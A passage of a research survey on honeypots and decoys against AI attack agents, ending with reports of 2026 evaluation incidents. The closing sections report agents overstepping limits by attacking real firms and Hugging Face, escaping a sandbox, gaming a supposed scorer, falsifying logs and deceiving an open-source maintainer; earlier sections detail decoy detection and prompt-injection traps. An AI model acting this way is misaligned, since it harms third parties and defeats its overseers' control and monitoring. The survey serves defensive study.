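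In April 2024 they found about 140,000 machines and suspected 15% of being honeypots. In January 2025 they found about 150,000, and the suspected share had risen to 25%. Roughly a third of the April suspects were low-confidence, and without them April's share would be about 10%.

Removing the suspected honeypots changes the trend as well as the total. The raw count rose by about 7% between the two dates, but the number of machines that appeared real fell from about 120,000 to about 112,000. Someone who ignored honeypots would have reported that exposure was getting worse.

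The error also varies greatly between protocols. In April, suspected honeypots made up about 8% of the machines using Modbus, the most common of the 17 protocols. For ProConOS, software that runs industrial controllers, they made up 92%, or 476 of 517 machines. A ProConOS survey that counted every machine that replied as real would have overstated the number of real systems more than twelvefold.

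Earlier surveys reported far fewer honeypots. Mladenov and colleagues list a 2016 survey that counted 65,000 machines, 0.1% of them honeypots, and a 2020 survey that counted 106,000, 8% of them honeypots. Two company reports from 2023 and 2024 gave totals of 100,000 and 109,000 without making clear whether they had considered honeypots. Some of the increase may come from better detection, so these figures don't show how fast the number of honeypots grew.

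Mladenov and colleagues checked their method on two honeypots they had set up themselves, and it identified both correctly. A large energy company confirmed that a machine the method had classed as real was real and exposed by accident, and a Dutch research network confirmed that researchers had set up four suspected honeypots. The general signs, such as network type and open ports, also identified 99.8% of the honeypots that imitated fuel-tank gauges and matched known software. But those honeypots are the badly disguised ones, so the method may do much worse on others.

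It can also err in the other direction. A company that runs genuine control software on a rented server would count as having a honeypot. If the method flags a share d of honeypots and a share f of real systems, and flags a share s overall, the true share of honeypots is

(s − f) / (d − f)

When the method flags 25% of all systems as honeypots (s) and wrongly flags 5% of real systems (f), the true share of honeypots is about 24% if the method catches 90% of them (d), and about 36% if it catches 60%. The checks on known software can't show which figure is closer, because d depends on honeypots nobody has recognised.

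### Innocent visitors

Within days, Censys found the two honeypots that Mladenov and colleagues had set up. Search services like Censys contact every address they can, and so do researchers looking for honeypots or vulnerable machines. Their scans make Spitzner's rule, that any connection to a honeypot is probably an attack, much less reliable on the public internet.

If the honeypot in the first section's example also received 90 visits a day from search services and researchers, the share of its alarms that were real would fall from 90% to 9%. Even a correct greeting in an industrial protocol isn't good evidence of hostility, because Censys sends such greetings to compile its index.

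The owner can ignore known scanning services, but attackers also use search engines to find targets. An innocent visit by an indexer may put the honeypot on a list that an attacker reads later, and the attacker's first connection may then be the attack. If the owner ignores everyone who connects only once, he will miss an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt.

A visitor's actions after connecting are better evidence. An indexer doesn't need to guess passwords, run commands or use a honeytoken. Public search engines can't reach inside a company's network, so the innocent visitors there are mostly the company's own inventory and security scanners and employees who mistype an address. The owner can list those scanners in advance, which makes the simple rule work much better there.

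Attackers who mistake a real system for a decoy don't always leave it alone. A person who thinks a machine is part of an exercise may attack it more freely, and AI agents have attacked real organisations that they took for test targets.

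## How AI attackers respond to decoys

An AI agent that attacks a decoy may have missed the clues, noticed them without concluding that the machine was a decoy, or reached that conclusion and attacked anyway. Most studies measure only one or two of these possibilities, so their results can seem to contradict each other. In 2026, one group of researchers found that agents seldom recognised decoys, another found that agents could recognise nearly all of them, and a third found that models attacked systems they had just described as traps.

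Suppose an agent notices the signs of a decoy 90% of the time, draws the right conclusion from them in 90% of those cases, and then stops in 20% of the cases where it has concluded correctly. It will avoid only about 16% of decoys (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Better fingerprinting would hardly help this agent, but an instruction to leave suspected decoys alone might help it more.

### Agents that expect honeypots

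*Honeyval*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, Google and elsewhere, tests whether agents can tell decoys from real systems. The researchers used 16 small web applications, such as a forum, a shopping cart and a login service. Each had a secure version, a vulnerable version, a scripted decoy, and decoys in which an LLM made up the replies from a description of the application. The agent had to cause a specific harm, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password.

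Two of the four agents were ready-made coding agents, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The other two ran different models in a simple harness that the researchers wrote. The researchers told all four that they might be facing a honeypot and could report it and leave.

The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the LLM decoys and 30.7 to the scripted ones. They identified the LLM decoys as honeypots in 24% of runs on average, and the scripted ones far more often. These results are connected because an agent was supposed to leave once it recognised a decoy. The agents also couldn't succeed on a decoy, since it had no database to damage. A long session therefore shows that an agent kept trying, but it may have suspected that the system was a decoy for much of that time.

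In one set of runs, Gemini CLI called 33% of LLM decoys honeypots, but also 26% of real applications. If half the targets were decoys, its verdicts would be wrong 46.5% of the time, little better than guessing.

Gemini CLI may have flagged applications as honeypots mostly because it had failed to break into them. It broke into 86% of the vulnerable applications, so it abandoned at most 14% of those as honeypots. If half the runs were on vulnerable applications and half on secure ones, and it never flagged one after breaking in, it must have flagged at least 38% of the secure ones to reach its overall false-alarm rate of 26%. That would be higher than its rate on the decoys, which it also couldn't break into.

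The other agents' verdicts were more reliable. These agents commonly based their verdicts on replies that contradicted earlier ones or didn't fit the application's description. They also repeatedly mentioned slow replies and timeouts. LLM decoys typically took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds to reply, depending on the model, but the agents did not clearly detect the slower decoys more often.

The faster decoys were detected more often. In the main experiment, Gemini CLI detected 38% of the decoys that ran on the slower Gemini 3 Flash. Switching to another model, DiffusionGemma, cut the delay to 0.6 seconds, and Gemini CLI detected 50% of the decoys. Reusing stored replies cut the delay to 0.2 seconds, and it detected 79%. Stored replies come from other sessions, so they probably contradicted what the agent had already seen.

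The researchers also tried telling the LLM to deceive more actively. The table gives averages over all agents and decoy models. The last column shows how often the decoy passed tests of the application's normal functions.

| Instructions to the LLM | Requests per session | Detected | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the application | 78.5 | 24% | 84% |
| Also convince the attacker that it can't be hacked | 101.9 | 45% | 84% |
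| Also try prompt injection on a suspected AI agent | 49.1 | 50% | 62% |

Trying to convince the agent lengthened sessions by about 30% and nearly doubled detection. An owner who mainly wants to watch an attacker's methods might accept the higher detection, because the agent reveals a good deal before it leaves. Prompt injection was worse on every measure, partly because the LLMs also put injections in replies to harmless test requests. Results varied widely around these averages. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked a decoy running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction to convince it raised the number of requests from 70 to 112 and lowered detection from 11% to 6%.

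Warning an agent about honeypots did not consistently make it worse at attacking real systems. Claude Code broke into 92.5% of the vulnerable applications without the warning and 98.8% with it, while Gemini CLI's rate fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. Neither these results nor Ferguson-Walter and colleagues' experiment with people gives clear evidence that a rumour of honeypots alone would protect a real server.

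### Explaining the signs

The agents in *Honeyval* knew that honeypots existed, but nobody had told them what to look for. In *Rouxii*, published in September 2026, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis ran two versions of the same attack agent and told only one what to look for. In both versions, ordinary programs scanned and probed the network, while the LLM chose which programs to run and judged whether each service was real. The informed version also received a list of the known honeypot signs in each result and a rule for classifying honeypots.

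The decoys were Cowrie and two industrial honeypots, Conpot and GasPot. The researchers offered Cowrie, a real SSH server or no SSH, with or without Conpot and with or without GasPot, which made 11 combinations after excluding the empty one. They tested each combination twelve times with three freely available models of about 30 billion parameters each. They collected 1,544 reports, including those from runs with two older attack programs for comparison.

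The uninformed version correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypot services (19%), and the informed version identified 979 (97%). The known signs appeared in the results of nearly every run of both versions. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limits detection. That is partly right, since the uninformed models had the evidence and usually drew no conclusion from it. But the prompt pointed out the signs to the informed models, so the 97% shows that a model can apply a rule it has been given, which is much easier than working out the rule.

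Without help, the models did better on systems they probably knew from training. One of them, Gemma 4, identified all 48 Cowrie honeypots but none of the 288 services that Conpot and GasPot imitated. It noticed, for example, that Cowrie's SSH server accepted nonsensical user names. Someone had tested Ullrich's honeypot the same way in April.

The informed version wrongly called the real SSH server a honeypot in one of 142 verdicts, compared with seven of 142 for the uninformed version, so its high detection rate did not come from suspecting everything on SSH. But these were repeated tests of one kind of server. The test included no real industrial equipment, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have got a perfect score on those services. The decoys were also three well-known open-source programs, and researchers had already published signs that give them away.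 The result is weak evidence that an agent could detect a honeypot whose owner has removed those signs, and weaker evidence still that it could detect a new kind of honeypot.

The older attack programs showed that a decoy can waste an agent's time without deceiving it. PentestGPT reached a verdict on only 38% of the honeypots. It often connected to an imitated industrial device but sent nothing the device would recognise, then waited for a reply while the honeypot waited for a valid request. With one model, its rounds averaged 149 minutes, compared with about five for the uninformed version of Rouxii. In some runs PentestGPT then invented findings about services it had never examined.

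Recognising a honeypot did not determine what the agent did next. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the model for its next step, then asked again after telling it that honeypots were present. The model changed 40% of its planned attacks to avoidance when told, compared with 23% when not told. Some of these planned attacks targeted real services, so some of the caution was misplaced. Cordeiro and colleagues also showed that an agent could disrupt honeypots or corrupt their records, and reported the flaws to the developers.

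### Recognising a trap and attacking it

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a whitepaper from the security company Horizon3, reports that AI attackers took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human testers, and that models attacked 73% of the traps they had identified in their own reasoning. It recommends planting conspicuous decoys everywhere. Horizon3 sells decoys and so has an interest in this conclusion, which makes the study's design important.

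That study is *Honeyquest for LLMs*, by Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3. The researchers gave 21 models the 174 short texts from Kahlhofer and colleagues' questionnaire and asked which lines they would attack, but no agent attacked a computer. They collected 10,962 answers, which works out to three per model for each text. The human figure comes from the 47 people who answered the original questionnaire.

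The models marked more traps than people did, but they also marked more of the real weaknesses (77.6% compared with 44%). People marked real weaknesses 7 percentage points more often than traps, while the models marked them about 1 point less often. If marking a line counted as judging it genuine, and real weaknesses and traps were equally common, people would be wrong about 46.5% of the time and the models about 50.5%, both close to guessing. The questionnaire is good evidence that models are more likely than people to attack whatever they see, but it doesn't show that they are much easier to fool.

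This eagerness also removes one benefit of decoys. The false lines had distracted Kahlhofer and colleagues' participants from some real weaknesses, but Horizon3 found that they did not significantly distract the models, which tended to mark both the false lines and the real weaknesses. A decoy next to a vulnerable server may therefore alert defenders to an AI attacker without protecting the server.

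The whitepaper's three examples give limited support to the claim that models attack traps they have identified. Only one shows a model suspecting a particular line and attacking it anyway. In that example, Claude Opus 4.7 considers whether a very old version of the Apache web server is a honeypot's banner and decides that it is "worth probing". In another, Kimi K2.5 correctly calls two lines honeypot bait, then marks a third, also a trap, that it takes for a real weakness. In the remaining example, Claude Opus 4.8 states that nothing in the text looks like deliberate bait.

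That decision was reasonable because the questionnaire had no penalty for choosing a trap, so a model that was 99% sure an item was a trap still had something to gain by marking it. The lack of a penalty doesn't explain why the models differed from the human participants, who faced none either. People may bring their usual caution to a questionnaire, or not want to look foolish.

Snehal Antani, Horizon3's chief executive, offered another explanation in a Big Technology interview that his company sponsored. He said models learned hacking from capture-the-flag exercises and practice networks, and that they commit to a line of attack too early. This is plausible, since a conspicuous password file in such an exercise is often the intended way in, but the questionnaire didn't test it. Antani also said AI takes the bait 92% of the time. In the whitepaper, that is the figure for the four models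 with the highest rates, not the average.

Horizon3 reports that when models recognised a trap, they avoided it only 20% of the time. An agent that identified 97% of decoys, as the informed version of Rouxii did, but avoided only 20% of those would avoid about 19% of all decoys. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different models and very different tasks. The avoidance rate is probably the easier of the two to raise, because an attacker can instruct the agent to stay away from anything it suspects.

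### Decoys that react to the agent

Defenders can also exploit weaknesses specific to LLMs. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky hid valuable content from agents, planted honeytokens to attract them, and caught them in loops. These techniques exploited the models' biases, their limited memory, and the way they split text into fragments before processing it. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Ayzenshteyn's team reported protecting all 11 of its test machines, mostly without prompt injection. But the attackers in those tests had no method for recognising deception.

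These traps were in place before the attack, but several groups have since built decoys that change during it. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) adds a false page to a real website. Ordinary visitors have no reason to open it, but an agent searching for weaknesses will probably find it. An LLM writes the page's replies, using the real application's current state to keep them believable. The replies hint faintly at a weakness at first, and the hints become stronger if the agent keeps probing and refines its attack. Finally, the page asks for an API key, the credential that a program uses to access a paid service. If the deception works, the agent finds its operator's key and sends it to the defender.

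The researchers tested eight attack agents, each with two models, on a website with one real flaw. With three runs per combination, there were 48 runs against each defence:

| Defence | Successful attacks on the real flaw | API keys captured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (95.8%) | not applicable |
| A fixed false reply | 44 (91.7%) | 0 |
| Changing replies, with a request for the key after three exchanges | 43 (89.6%) | 5 (10.4%) |
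| AgentTrap | 38 (79.2%) | 9 (18.8%) |

AgentTrap still let nearly four fifths of attacks through. Most of its benefit also came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which accounted for six of the eight successes it prevented and all nine captured keys. Both were much more vulnerable when using the cheaper of their two models. With only three runs per combination, chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

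The reasons for failure are more useful than the averages. Three agents running on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused it for that reason, but they mostly went on to exploit the real flaw. A fourth agent, Strix, was safe because it runs its attack tools in a separate environment where the key isn't accessible. It couldn't have sent the key even if the model had believed the page.

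Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, go further and build a whole false computer while the agent explores it. They first tested six kinds of fixed decoy on six models and found that, on average, these influenced less than a fifth of the agents' first 20 steps. Their own system works as follows:

1. The agent sends a command to the decoy. If it concerns a file or service that already exists there, ordinary software answers from a record of the decoy's contents.
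2. If the agent asks for something new, a small LLM proposes a reply and the facts needed to support it. A request for a settings file, for example, might produce the address of an internal database and an account name.
3. The software checks that the reply fits the command, agrees with the record and reveals no real secrets. If the proposal fails, the agent receives an error message.
4. If the proposal passes, the software adds the new facts to the record and sends the reply. The database address is now a lead for the agent to follow.

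To train the small LLM, the researchers had a larger model propose several decoys for the same situation, tested each on a simulated attacker, and selected the one that best kept the attacker engaged. The small LLM therefore learned which replies are plausible and which keep an agent busy.

In tests with four attacker models on 15 web applications, the decoy received 49.9% of the agents' tool calls. After an agent first entered the decoy, 57.2% of its actions took place there. Of the agents' reports that they had finished, 89.5% were based on false evidence. No agent broke into a real application in any of three attempts.

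This looks much better than AgentTrap, but the real targets were probably harder. The applications came from CVE-Bench, a collection of real web applications with known flaws. In another study using this collection, attackers broke into only half to two thirds of the applications even without a defence, whereas nearly every attack on AgentTrap's undefended website succeeded. An agent is easier to divert when it is having trouble with the real target and the decoy seems to offer progress.

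### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentTrap and AgentSnare leave the real flaw reachable, so they protect the application only as long as the agent prefers the decoy. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) remove that choice. They set up a "shadow", a complete copy of the application with its own network and false secrets. Once an agent has revealed itself, they send all its later requests to the shadow.

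Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code, lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely, and designs false pages and honeytokens. During the attack, an ordinary program follows these plans without calling an LLM. A client becomes suspect when it sends a typical attack pattern or a burst of requests for pages that don't exist. If it then opens a false page, uses a honeytoken or attacks one of the listed places, the program sends that request and all later ones to the shadow. The client can't return to the real application, which would be a serious problem for an ordinary user who triggered the system by mistake.

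Roh and colleagues tested this on two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-source attack framework ARTEX, which they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

| Attacker and applications | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with the fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 from CVE-Bench | 26 | 5 |
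| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 defended ARTEX runs on CVE-Bench were invalid, far too few to explain the effect. ARTEX's exploits also succeeded against the shadow in 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones, so ARTEX could still carry out working attacks, but the defence had moved them to another machine. On CVE-Bench, the program sent ARTEX to the shadow after a median of six requests and 27 seconds.

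The researchers also tried adding an LLM that created new bait on the shadow during the attack, along with extra rules for identifying attackers. Across 51 pairs of runs, ARTEX exploited only the shadow 26 times with the fixed plan and 29 times with these additions. It reported a false secret as genuine 10 times with the fixed plan and 17 times with the additions. Neither difference was statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the results for AgentSnare, which has to keep an agent interested, because an agent on the shadow is attacking the wrong machine whether or not the bait interests it.

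ARTEX's final reports are better evidence than Horizon3's questionnaire of what an agent does when it suspects a decoy, because they came after actual attacks. With the defence in place, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in 20 of those it hadn't broken into anything. In five runs, it called one item a decoy but reported another planted item as genuine. In one of these, it tried a leaked password, labelled the password a decoy when the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. If such differences between models are common, a defender who can identify the attacker's model, as Pasquini and colleagues try to do, could choose a decoy to suit that model.

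Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with blocking the client once it was identified. Blocking might have protected the real applications just as well. If so, the shadow's advantage would be that the owner could watch the attack and the attacker might leave with false information.

### What a prepared attacker could change

The 19% detection rate in *Rouxii* depends most on the attacker not knowing the decoy's signs, since a longer prompt raised it to 97%. An attacker can write such a prompt once and give it to any number of agents. Defenders can make the prompt's list of known signs out of date by changing those signs, but the scans of the whole internet showed that many owners are slow to do this.

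This objection applies less to *Honeyval*. Its agents expected honeypots and had permission to leave, yet on average they missed about three quarters of the LLM decoys. They lacked a procedure for checking. An agent could ask the same question twice and compare the answers, or measure whether simple requests always take several seconds. The second test would have caught most of these decoys, though it would also reject some slow real servers. The 24% detection rate is therefore probably well below what the same models could achieve with modest preparation.

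An attacker with something to lose can also set up the agent to act on its suspicions. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes that a fixed script may keep working on a decoy once it has chosen it, while an LLM agent can reconsider whether the machine is worth more effort. Pasquini and colleagues mention attack agents by Xie and colleagues that may skip machines they suspect. Horizon3's models had no such reason to hold back, so the fact that they chose traps is weak evidence of how an agent told to avoid them would behave.

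Capturing API keys with AgentTrap depends heavily on the attacker being careless. An attacker can prevent it without a smarter model by running the tools where they can't access the key, as Strix already does.

Roh and colleagues' system should work better against a suspicious agent, because it can move the agent to the shadow without the agent having to believe anything. The researchers also told their attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts, although they gave them no procedure for detecting decoys. The system's weak point is identifying which requests come from the same attacker. In the experiments, all the attacker's requests arrived through a separate entrance, so the program didn't have to do this. On the internet, an attacker could search for weaknesses from one address and exploit them from another. The second address would have no history of suspicious requests, and its first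 request might be the working exploit.

Alarms from false credentials probably lose the least effectiveness when an attacker is prepared for decoys. An agent can reread a file or repeat a question at little risk, but it usually can't find out whether a password works without trying it. ARTEX discovered that one password was false by trying to log in, which is what a honeytoken is meant to detect. A well-prepared agent could avoid the alarm by not using any password it doubts, but it would then miss some real ones.

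## AI tests that reached real organisations

Most of the AI attackers described so far belonged to the researchers who built the decoys. AI companies use the same arrangement to test how well a new model can hack. They put a false target on a closed network, order the model to attack it and record what happens. Unlike the operator of an ordinary honeypot, the tester owns the attacker as well as the target and has to keep the attacker inside the network.

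An AI agent under test is in one way easier to contain than an intruder on a honeypot, because it normally has no second computer from which to check whether its traffic arrives. The tester can therefore block all traffic and tell the agent that there is no connection. The main reason to allow any traffic is that agents sometimes need to download software.

In other ways, the tester has a harder job than the honeypot operator. Testers often switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version of a model, because they want to measure its full ability. A honeypot fails when an intruder realises the target is fake, but a test can do harm when the agent mistakes a real target for a fake one. The tester then can't argue that the attacker would have hit the same victim from another machine.

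In 2026, agents under test at two AI companies and a British government institute went after real organisations.

### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed one. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports the results. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

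All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden string. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look and described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. They belonged to a test environment from Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run such tests, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed the connection until the review. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and they hadn't noticed anything either.

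Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it can reach one. In two of the three incidents, Claude looked beyond the intended target only after having trouble with it, and most runs probably didn't have that trouble.

In the first incident, Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. It collected credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the systems as real in all four runs, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two runs, after recognising the systems as real, it then argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

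Anthropic writes that when a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. Anthropic's description of the runs supports that explanation for only two of the four and gives no reason for the other two.

In its test environment, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional firm's new employees to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package didn't exist, so Claude decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the firm's computers to install it. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to raise money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require one.

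The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware. Claude's code sent back that company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into its infrastructure.

Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and that this was "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its secure connections and the computers gave the year as 2026. When strangers' scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

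These clues were very weak evidence, because a model trained on older data will probably also find a surprising date and unfamiliar certificates on the real internet. The model's trouble opening an account was better evidence, because few simulations would include a whole market of email providers and telephone numbers.

The model also needed to weigh the possible harm, not just decide which explanation was likelier. The attacker's threshold from the section on measuring decoys, V/(V + C), applies here with real and false targets exchanged. V is now the value of finishing the exercise and C is the harm to a victim, and the model should continue only if the probability that the target is real is below the threshold. If the harm would be 999 times the value, the threshold is 0.1%. A model that was 95% sure it was in a simulation should still stop, because the remaining 5% chance that the target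 is real is 50 times the threshold.

The third incident involved an unreleased research model. It couldn't reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others online and broke into one company's web application with well-known techniques. For most of the run it treated everything it found as simulated. Then it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped on its own.

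Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better, since Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three and the research model the newest. Even the research model, though, stopped only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents, and the comparison is weaker still because each model had a different task and saw different clues.

Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts for its review, and they missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. In its follow-up of 9 September, Anthropic says it found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as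 before. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it found no more cases. SecurityWeek reports only that it found none of comparable or greater severity, which does not rule out less severe ones.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open, but OpenAI's agents had to break out of their test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct internet connection but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They used a previously unknown flaw in that server to send requests to the internet. Because many agents shared the server, they also used it to leave each other messages.

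The agents eventually attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack. The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's own systems. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure.

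METR's investigators, two from its staff and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had been thinking. Agents often described their own actions as unintended, and the investigators found none that mistook the attack on Hugging Face for part of the test. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another admitted that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

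This evidence comes from automated scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, and METR did much of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the summaries may be too charitable to the agents. But that bias would favour concluding that the agents had misunderstood the rules, so it makes the finding that they understood them more credible. The agents had also been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

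A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents' false belief was about how OpenAI would mark their work. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted the right answer without attacking anybody. But they thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. As far as METR understands, OpenAI ran no such check. The attack on Hugging Face was largely an attempt to get round this supposed check. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 apparently hoped to learn about the scorer or get access to it.

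Tasks that no model had ever solved contributed to this. According to OpenAI, they made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training also contributed. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later found that it had sometimes rewarded the model during training for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

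OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the server. They rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm and four days before OpenAI connected that alarm to the break-in.

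### The AI Security Institute's live runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, left the internet connection open to measure what an agent could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, including online tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agents had received no explicit list of things they mustn't do online.

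In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates may exaggerate the difference between the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

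In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

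AISI can't yet say whether the agents knew that these people were real, and calls its evidence mixed. An error in the prompt had led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within the rules, a situation similar to OpenAI's impossible tasks. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

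### Three causes and their remedies

The incidents had three main causes, in different combinations:

| Agents | Wrong configuration | False belief about the target | Pursuit of the goal despite knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | At first | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's research model | Yes | Until late in the run | No; it stopped |
| OpenAI's agents | Partly; the network was meant to be closed, but many tasks were probably impossible | No | Yes |
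| AISI's agents | In some prompts; the open connection was deliberate | Unclear | Unclear |

A wrong configuration is the easiest fault to correct. Before a run, the tester can try to reach an outside address from every machine that the agent might control, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. Anthropic accepts that checking all the routes to the internet beforehand would have helped, and now plans more rigorous checks on the firms that supply its tests. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. According to a summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), it also halted training temporarily. AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access, and is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges.

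OpenAI's network was supposed to be closed already, so OpenAI needed stronger barriers. It removed the package server from the test environment and is putting risky agents behind two separate layers of network controls. The second layer is important because there are so many agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way through one layer. If the tester runs 20,000 agents, the order of magnitude METR gives for OpenAI, there is an 86% chance that at least one gets out, and it may tell the others how. A second layer equally hard to get through would cut this to about 0.02%, but only if the two layers had no weakness in common, such as a server that every agent can reach and that can itself reach the internet.

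Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online at all if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. With a list of permitted addresses, the model only has to check whether a target is on the list, not judge whether it is real. A firewall can enforce the same list if the model makes a mistake.

Test designers should also stop giving fictional companies the names of real ones. According to the software vendor Hexnode, OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had attacked a real website because of such a name. Internet standards reserve some web address endings, such as `.test`, so that nobody can register addresses that use them. These addresses would be safe, but the model would recognise from them that it was in a test, which may change how it behaves. A designer who wants a realistic name can register it before the test.

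More information won't stop an agent that already knows it is doing something wrong. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions, and Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company. Better instructions may still make such behaviour rarer. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task when they had its public products' harness and standing instructions. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, which might have been enough because individual agents made the main breakthroughs in that attack.

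The tester therefore needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. Both companies' public models have filters that would probably have blocked most of these attacks, but a test of full ability has to run without those filters. OpenAI has instead expanded a system that reads the agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event. If the alert is serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the run. OpenAI claims that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim. Anthropic and AISI are also introducing closer monitoring of their tests, and AISI will check that agents can solve each task in the intended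 way.

Monitoring depends on accurate records, and OpenAI's agents tried to falsify theirs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. However, METR found false command outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI had given it. All were small and obvious experiments, and the two organisations may have meant different logs. The remedy, as with Sebek on honeypots, is to record from outside the machine the attacker controls.

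OpenAI is also adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research network. It doesn't describe them, but they would most obviously be fake credentials used as honeytokens. These would be well suited to catching agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents collected every credential they could find.

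## What a decoy environment can show about an AI system's offensive ability

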